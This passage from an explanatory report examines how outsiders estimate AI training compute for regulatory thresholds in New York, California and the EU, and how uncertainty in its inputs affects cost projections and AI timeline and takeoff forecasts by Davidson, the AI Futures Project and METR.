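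New York's RAISE Act originally used compute costs too. Its test for a frontier model combined 1e26 operations with a cost of more than $100 million, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports. Distilled models had a lower cost threshold of $5 million, according to JD Supra. The strictest duties applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models.

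Such a total also depends on whether the law treats experiments as training. If a company spent $20 million on final runs, and these made up 10% to 23% of its research and development compute, as they did at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, including experiments would raise the total to about $90 million to $200 million. That difference alone could determine whether the company counted as a large developer.

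A 2026 amendment removed this question. The strictest duties now apply to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). California's SB 53, passed after the veto, uses the same limit. Revenue is easier to check because companies already record it in their accounts. But it measures the size of a business, so a well-funded start-up could spend a billion dollars on a training run and escape the strictest duties until its revenue passed the limit.

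Both states kept the compute threshold of 1e26 operations, so outsiders still need compute estimates. Davis Polk notes that the threshold includes later training and fine-tuning of the same model. The example run has a 15% chance of exceeding 1e26 FLOP. If its developer later used another 2e25 FLOP for reinforcement learning, and the relative uncertainty in the total stayed the same, the chance would rise to 30%.

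### Which input to verify first

A regulator needs to know which input could change the decision, and a variance ranking doesn't show this. The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before deciding. If the decision would be the same whatever an input's true value, learning that input has no value for that decision.

Suppose an outsider estimates a model's training compute at 7e24 FLOP from chip-hours, which are uncertain by a factor of 2.8, and utilization, which is uncertain by a factor of 1.5. The combined uncertainty is the usual factor of 3. The regulator classifies the model as above or below 1e25 FLOP, whichever is more likely. For now, it classifies the model as below, with a 30% chance of being wrong.

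| Input learned | Share of variance on the log scale | Chance that the verdict changes | Chance of a wrong verdict afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 86% | 28% | 10% |
| Utilization | 14% | 7% | 29% |
| PUE | 0% | 0% | 30% |

Chip-hours account for about six times as much of the variance as utilization, but learning the chip-hours reduces the chance of a wrong verdict on the compute threshold by almost 20 times as much as learning utilization does. If a wrong verdict in either direction caused harm equivalent to €10 million, learning the chip-hours would be worth up to €1.9 million, and learning utilization only about €100,000. Learning PUE would be worth nothing because PUE does not appear in the compute formula.

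A quicker check is to calculate the value at which each input, on its own, would bring the estimate to the threshold. Chip-hours would have to be 43% higher than estimated, which is well within their range. Utilization would have to be 57% instead of 40%, which is close to the top of its range.

The same check shows that the regulator needs no further information about the example run if the threshold is 1e25 FLOP. The run's chip-hours would have to be a fifth of the estimate to bring it below the threshold, and even the low end of their range gives 1.8e25 FLOP. Compute is as uncertain as in the previous case, and the variance shares are identical, but almost nothing the regulator could plausibly learn would change the run's classification.

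Sometimes the most useful fact to learn is one for which the estimator has not set a range. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the number format. If the outsider assumed 16-bit arithmetic but the developer used 8-bit arithmetic throughout, at the same utilization, the estimate would double from 7e24 to 1.4e25 FLOP. Asking which format the developer used could therefore be more useful than asking for a precise utilization figure, and so could asking about discarded synthetic data.

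### Estimating compute from metered electricity

PUE and power matter again if an outsider starts from an electricity meter. The energy formula then runs backwards:

compute = electricity × peak speed × utilization / (average power per chip × PUE)

If electricity is in kilowatt-hours and power is in kilowatts, the result must be multiplied by 3,600. With the example run's values, 5.4 GWh of electricity implies about 7e24 FLOP. If the meter recorded only this run's electricity, the remaining uncertainty is a factor of 1.6, and the chance of exceeding 1e25 FLOP is 11%. If busier chips also draw more power, with the correlation of 0.7 used earlier, the factor falls to 1.36 and the chance to 3%.

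Utilization is still the first input to check. PUE alone could not move the estimate across the threshold, because it would have to be 0.80 and PUE cannot be less than 1. Power would have to be 0.68 kW per chip, which is below the example's range but not below every average that Newkirk and colleagues measured. But which inputs could change the result depends on how close the estimate is to the threshold. If the estimate from the meter were 9.5e24 FLOP, using a PUE of 1.08 instead of 1.14 would be enough to cross the threshold, and Epoch AI uses 1.08 for models from 2025.

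An outsider may not know how much of the site's electricity the training run used. If that share is uncertain by a factor of 2, it accounts for 68% of the variance in the estimate when the inputs are independent, and the chance that the run exceeds the threshold rises from 11% to 24%. A list of the other jobs at the site would then be more useful than a better PUE figure.

### The case for a compute threshold

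Erben and colleagues defend thresholds mainly on practical grounds. A developer can estimate compute before training and knows it before release, whereas many of a model's capabilities become clear only in later tests. The calculation takes little effort, and outsiders can check some of it without access to trade secrets. Compute also correlates with spending, so a threshold directs regulation towards the developers with the most resources.

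Training compute also appears to be linked to capability. Across 231 language models, those trained with more compute generally predicted text better. Developers also can't easily avoid the threshold by using less compute, because with the same techniques, a model trained with less compute tends to be less capable.

Crossing the AI Act's threshold only creates a presumption, so errors near the threshold are less serious. A provider whose model is above it can argue that the model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones, and the Commission can designate a model that is below it. An estimate that could be off by a factor of 3 might be acceptable for choosing which models to examine, but not as the only basis for deciding which are dangerous.

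### The case against

The threshold's weakness is that compute is an imperfect measure of risk. Before the guidelines were final, the AI Office described training compute as "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" in a working document that Pinsent Masons quotes. Better algorithms and data steadily reduce the compute a given capability requires, and later training stages can improve a model with little extra compute. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% as much compute as its original training. This is one test, and they caution that small models still seem to lack the broader reasoning ability of large ones.

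Measuring compute more precisely does little to solve this problem. Suppose a model's capability depends on compute multiplied by training efficiency, and efficiency is uncertain by a factor of 3. If compute is known to within a factor of 1.3, the product is uncertain by a factor of 3.1. Knowing compute exactly would reduce this only to 3. The relationship between capability and harm is also uncertain, because people may adapt to a capability or develop defences against it.

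Erben and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of capability, and they would raise the threshold to 1e26 FLOP and review it twice a year. This change would reduce the probability that the example run exceeds the threshold from 99% to 15%, without any new information about the run. Regulators could examine each remaining model more closely, but they would rely more on the Commission's power of designation to cover smaller models with dangerous capabilities.

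## Using the analysis in forecasts of AI development

Forecasters use estimates of past training runs to predict runs that nobody has started yet. Many of their models begin with a product of three inputs:

effective compute = spending on the run × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

The first two inputs give training compute in FLOP. Algorithmic efficiency measures how much developers get out of each operation compared with a base year, so it doubles when they learn to train an equally capable model with half the compute. The forecaster then assumes what an AI can do at each level of effective compute, and uses that assumption to convert a trend in spending and chip prices into a predicted date for some capability.

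### Extrapolating the cost of the largest run

The simplest forecast covers only spending. It can start from GPT-4's amortized cost of $40 million in March 2023 and apply the growth rate that Cottier and colleagues found, 2.4 times a year with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. For January 2027, 3.8 years after GPT-4's release, the projected cost is $40 million multiplied by the growth rate to the power of 3.8.

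| Growth per year | Cost in January 2027 | Cost reaches $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 times | $0.56 billion | November 2027 |
| 2.4 times | $1.1 billion | November 2026 |
| 2.9 times | $2.3 billion | March 2026 |

This range is too narrow because it treats the $40 million as exact. That figure is uncertain by a factor of about 3.7. The growth rate is uncertain by a factor of only about 1.2, but this error compounds every year. After t years, the factor for the forecast is:

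ln(k total)² = ln(3.7)² + ( t × ln(1.2) )²

For January 2027, the combined uncertainty is a factor of 4.4 in either direction, which gives a 90% interval of about $0.25 billion to $4.9 billion. Uncertainty in the starting figure accounts for 77% of the variance on the logarithmic scale. The growth rate contributes as much as the starting figure about seven years after the starting date, and accounts for two thirds of the variance after ten years. Better evidence on what GPT-4 cost would therefore help most with a forecast for 2027, while studying the growth trend would help more with one for the mid-2030s.

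The formula assumes that the two errors are independent. They are slightly correlated, because GPT-4 comes near the end of the data, so overestimating its cost would also make the fitted trend steeper. The effect is probably small, because GPT-4 is only one of 41 models.

For the purchase price of the hardware, the growth rate becomes the larger source of uncertainty sooner, after about four years. Cottier and colleagues estimated that price to within a factor of 2 and found that it grew 2.5 times a year, with an interval of 2.1 to 3.0. Extrapolating GPT-4's hardware price of $800 million at 2.5 times a year gives $26 billion for January 2027.

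Excluding the TPU-trained models gives a growth rate of 3.0 times a year, which raises the projected amortized cost for January 2027 from $1.1 billion to $2.6 billion, above the highest figure in the table.

### Comparing the projections with later runs

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, provides a rough check on the trend. The projected training cost for that month is $305 million, or $200 million to $470 million across the range of growth rates. Epoch AI estimated the model's cost at $490 million, 1.6 times the central projection. A gap of that size is unsurprising given the uncertainty in both estimates.

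Statements by developers pointed to faster growth. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in April 2024 that a single training run would probably cost close to $1 billion that year. The trend gives only $190 million for the end of 2024. Cottier and colleagues cite his statement as a reason costs might pass $1 billion sooner than they projected, but it was a prediction about the industry, not a disclosed cost.

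They also projected the power capacity of training clusters, meaning the power a cluster would draw with every server at its rated power, plus cooling and losses. Capacity had grown 2.2 times a year, with an interval of 1.9 to 2.6. The largest capacity was about 35 MW, for Google's Gemini Ultra, announced in December 2023. At 2.2 times a year, a training run would need 1 GW in early 2028. It would reach that level in mid-2027 at 2.6 times a year and in early 2029 at 1.9.

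For July 2025, the same trend gives about 120 MW. Assuming Grok 4's estimated 310 GWh was spread over three to six months, its cluster had a capacity of about 95 to 190 MW, which is roughly in line with both projections.

More recent evidence is harder to interpret. Outsiders cannot tell whether a training run has already cost $1 billion, because there are no public compute estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026. A 1 GW data center would not show whether the power projection is correct either, because its owner may divide the site between training, experiments and running finished models.

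### Davidson's takeoff model

A forecast of capability also needs an estimate of how much compute that capability requires. For example, in an influential 2023 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson estimates how long AI will take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to 100%. He calls this period takeoff. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can perform virtually all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional.

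His best guess is that training AGI would take 1e36 FLOP with the algorithms of 2020. AI that could perform 20% of tasks would take a ten-thousandth of that, a gap of four orders of magnitude. Without help from AI, he expects effective compute to grow by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, so crossing the gap would take eight years. He then refined this calculation in steps:

| Step | Length of takeoff |
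|---|---|
| Dividing the gap by average growth | 8 years |
| Modelling investment in more detail | 12 years |
| Letting AI speed up research and the economy | 5 years |
| Sampling inputs, with compatible gaps and training requirements | about 4 years |
| Allowing for research being easier to automate than other work | about 3 years |

The fourth step deals with dependent inputs. Davidson thought that 1e27 FLOP would not be enough for AI to perform 20% of tasks. The gap between that requirement and the requirement for AGI must therefore be below nine orders of magnitude if AGI takes 1e36 FLOP, and below four if it takes only 1e31. Drawing the AGI requirement and the gap independently would combine small requirements with gaps above these limits. Excluding those combinations lowered the median gap from 4 to about 3.3 orders of magnitude.

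Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a simulation of AI takeoff with 10,000 samples. In the middle 80% of results, takeoff lasts from 0.8 to 12.5 years. Setting the inputs to aggressive values together gives 0.4 years, and setting them to conservative values together gives 27 years.

The forecast date of AGI depends far more on the assumed training requirement than on errors in estimates of present-day compute. If training compute grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, a factor-of-3 error in the compute of today's largest run moves the date by about one year, while lowering the requirement from 1e36 to 1e31 FLOP moves it ten years earlier.

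The requirement also affects the speed of takeoff. One definition of a slow takeoff is that world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* puts the chance of this at 74% when the median requirement is 1e36 FLOP and 49% when it is 1e31 FLOP. A lower requirement speeds up takeoff because the gap has to be smaller and because developers still have room to devote a larger share of the world's chips to one run.

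These comparisons rank training requirements high, but they do not divide the variance among all the inputs. Epoch AI also published an analysis of which parameters matter most, but calls it "superficial".

### The AI Futures Model

The *AI Futures Model* (2025) derives the compute requirement differently, from a trend in AI performance. It was published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures their time horizon, which is the length of software task an AI completes at a given success rate. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. The forecasters extrapolate the trend in time horizon to a point at which they think AI could replace all of a company's programmers, which gives the effective compute for what they call an Automated Coder. They then simulate how growth in compute, the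 number of researchers and automation raise effective compute to that level.

The model has 33 parameters. A basic sensitivity analysis found that five were the most influential, and these are the main controls on the model's website. One of the most influential parameters sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last.

The group's explanation of why its forecast changed indicates how much compute growth matters. With median parameters, the model behind *AI 2027* put a related milestone, the superhuman coder, in January 2027, while the new model puts it in December 2031.

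| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from partly automated research | 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Treating compute for experiments as an input to research | 1 year |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time horizon trend | 1 year |

Slower growth in compute and staff together accounts for about a fifth of the delay, half as much as the new treatment of automation. These shares come from comparing two models, and they do not rank the inputs by uncertainty. An input can be very uncertain even if the forecasters did not change their central estimate of it.

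Some inputs to the simulations are sampled with correlations. Faster improvement in coding, for example, tends to go with faster improvement in research taste, the ability to choose promising experiments and learn from them. The feedback from research taste is at least as strong as in the model behind *AI 2027* in 17% of all simulations, and in 35% of those where the superhuman coder arrives in 2027. The correlation set between these inputs explains only part of the difference, because some parameters speed up progress both before and after that milestone.

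Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, is unsure that early arrival and fast takeoff go together. If AI arrives late, developers may have so much compute by then that progress becomes very fast. An analysis that pairs late arrival with fast takeoff would test how much the results depend on the assumed correlation.

### METR's eight-parameter model

Thomas Kwa of METR considered the AI Futures Model too complex and too sensitive to time horizons. His research note of February 2026, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, has eight parameters and does not use time horizons at all. It has two main equations:

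growth rate of S = ( L / (1 − f) )^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

ln( f / (1 − f) ) = v × ln( C × S / E )

S is algorithmic efficiency, C is compute, L is human labour and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. E is the effective compute at which f reaches one half. As f rises, people concentrate on the remaining tasks, so automating half of the tasks doubles the labour on each of the others. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute to research.

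The parameter β sets how quickly progress becomes harder. Kwa's range for β is 0.3 to 1. When S has risen a hundredfold, keeping the same growth rate takes 4 times as much research input at the low end of that range and 100 times as much at the high end. The parameter v sets how quickly better AI leads to more automation. Going from 50% to 73% automation requires effective compute to rise by a factor of e^(1/v), which is between 4.5 and 67 for Kwa's 1/v range of 1.5 to 4.2.

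He drew the uncertain parameters independently from triangular distributions, except for α and ζ, which he derived from two other quantities. The median year for 99% automation was 2032. For the sensitivity analysis, he set one parameter at a time to a series of values, sampled the others, and recorded the median year for each value. Higher values of β and 1/v delayed 99% automation most, and the other parameters had modest effects. The median year was 2034 when β was 0.9, and it reached 2036 only when 1/v exceeded 3.6.

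Unlike a tornado chart, this method lets the other inputs vary over their ranges. It is closer to the first-order Sobol index, but Kwa plotted the median instead of the average and did not calculate shares of variance. His charts therefore show the effect, in years, of changing one input, but not what proportion of the uncertainty would disappear if that input became known.

The method can also miss interactions. If a parameter brought the date forward in half the simulations and delayed it in the other half, the median date might hardly move. The total-effect index would detect the parameter's influence.

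A hand calculation shows why v matters so much. If effective compute grew at a constant rate, the time to 99% automation would be:

years = (1/v) × [ ln(0.99 / 0.01) − ln( f₀ / (1 − f₀) ) ] / ln(yearly growth)

Here f₀ is the automated share in January 2026, which METR puts between 0.25 and 0.5. Each year, compute grows by a factor of 2.6 and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 5, so effective compute grows by a factor of 13. With f₀ at 0.375 and 1/v at 2.85, the middle of each range, the calculation gives 5.7 years, or late 2031. This is close to the simulated median because the calculation omits two effects that roughly offset each other: the acceleration from automation and the later slowdown in compute growth and algorithmic progress.

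| Input changed | Values | Year of 99% automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 | 2029 to 2034 |
| Automated share in January 2026 | 0.5 to 0.25 | early 2031 to early 2032 |
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | 3 instead of 5 times a year | early 2033 |
| Growth in compute | 2 instead of 2.6 times a year | early 2032 |

Kwa fixed the path of compute and the current growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, so his sensitivity analysis does not cover them. Yet he names the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of the two main uncertainties behind AI timelines. In the hand calculation, lowering the growth of algorithmic efficiency from 5 to 3 times a year delays 99% automation by 1.4 years, slightly more than the date shifts when today's automated share is varied across its whole range. The finding that two parameters dominate therefore applies only to the parameters he varied.

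By contrast, an error that scales every compute estimate by the same factor does not change the forecast date. The model sets E from the share of research that is automated today, so tripling every compute figure would also triple E. Estimates of training compute therefore affect this forecast only through their growth rate.

Sampling β and 1/v independently may also make late dates look too unlikely. Kwa argues that dates after 2036 would require both a high β and slow automation. If both distributions are symmetrical, the chance that β exceeds 0.9 and 1/v exceeds 3.6 is about 0.4% with independent sampling. It would be 4% if β and 1/v always rose and fell together.

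### The dispute over the shape of the curve

Kwa's main criticism of the AI Futures Model concerns the parameter that makes each doubling of the time horizon easier or harder. He found that changing this parameter could move the date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to settle on a value for the parameter.

This parameter is in effect a choice of equation. If each doubling takes d times as long as the one before, n doublings take:

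total time = time for the first doubling × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

At d = 1 the formula reduces to n times the first doubling, which is ordinary exponential growth. Below 1, growth is superexponential and the horizon reaches infinity within a finite time. Suppose the first doubling takes four months:

| Each doubling takes | 8 doublings | 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 1.9 years | 2.9 years |
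| The same time | 2.7 years | 6.7 years |
| 5% more time | 3.2 years | 11.0 years |

The AI Futures Model applies this idea to effective compute instead of calendar time. The shape of the curve matters more the further a forecaster has to extrapolate. Kokotajlo asks whether an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one month or 100 years. The difference is about ten doublings, or more than three years at four months each.

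By comparison, errors in measuring the horizon hardly affect the date. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that horizons at an 80% success rate should perhaps be about 20% longer, and finds that an increase of up to 50% is hard to rule out. If the horizon doubles every four months, a 20% increase would bring the date forward by about one month, and a 50% increase by just over two months.

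The AI Futures Project defends superexponential growth on theoretical grounds. If AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, its time horizon must become infinite, which cannot happen under exponential growth. The model also lets users choose exponential or slower growth. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, exponential growth delays the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. If the horizon also doubles about every four months, as it has in recent years, the Automated Coder arrives in 2030.

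Kokotajlo's delay is much smaller than the range in Kwa's criticism, probably because the two calculations use different values for the other parameters. AI Futures Project also reports that Kokotajlo doubts those parameters should stay fixed when the shape of the growth curve changes. Someone who believes in exponential growth has to interpret a given horizon differently, and might therefore expect an Automated Coder at a different horizon. Changing only the shape could then combine inconsistent assumptions.

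The theoretical argument is reasonable, but it leaves open when the curve should start to bend. The evidence is also inconclusive. The time horizon has grown faster since 2024, as it would on a superexponential curve, but so have scores on benchmarks for which nobody expects such a curve. Kokotajlo leans towards another explanation, that companies rapidly increased their spending on reinforcement learning and cannot keep increasing it at the same pace.

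Kwa's model excludes superexponential growth in capability, which avoids the dispute and makes the model easier to understand. But its ranking therefore cannot show how much the shape of capability growth matters. Davidson also fixed the shape of his curve relating training compute to the share of tasks AI can perform. He suspected that the width of the gap mattered more than the shape, but his simulation could not test this with the shape fixed.

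### What a ranking can tell a safety researcher

A ranking is most useful for choosing what to study next. Kwa's result suggests measuring how quickly better AI leads to more automation. He proposes repeated experiments on how much AI speeds up researchers, tests of older models on work that people now give to newer ones, and counts of the tasks that companies automate each year. Kokotajlo would also rather have a trend in how much AI speeds up programmers than a trend in time horizons. Their agreement is a better reason to run such experiments than either model's ranking alone, but the experiments are worth the cost only if their results could change a decision.

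The researcher also has to choose an output that fits the decision being made. In Davidson's model, a smaller gap shortens takeoff but can delay AGI, because AI starts to speed up research later. Someone planning how society could respond during takeoff needs to know which inputs affect its length, while someone judging whether a five-year project will finish in time needs the ranking of inputs for the date AGI arrives.

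A sensitivity analysis ranks only the parameters in a model, so it cannot establish that the forecast is right. For example, the model behind *AI 2027* implicitly assumed that software progress does not become harder as it advances. Because this assumption was not a parameter, a sensitivity analysis could not have ranked it, yet the corresponding parameter in Kwa's model, β, is one of the two that matter most.

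Some forecasters adjust their results for such errors by hand. Eli Lifland, another member of the AI Futures Project, moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of data. He moved the 90th percentile much further, from 2062 to 2085. These adjustments are judgements, but they account for uncertainty that the simulation leaves out.

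Agreement between models is weak evidence if they share assumptions. Kwa's median of 2032 matches Lifland's adjusted date, but Kwa took many of his parameter values from other forecasting models, including the one he was simplifying. He also considers it infeasible to test his model on past data because AI automated little research before 2025.

Forecasters can say in advance which observations would change their minds. Kokotajlo, for example, wrote in December 2025 that he would expect advanced AI sooner if AI companies' revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and later if it at most doubled.
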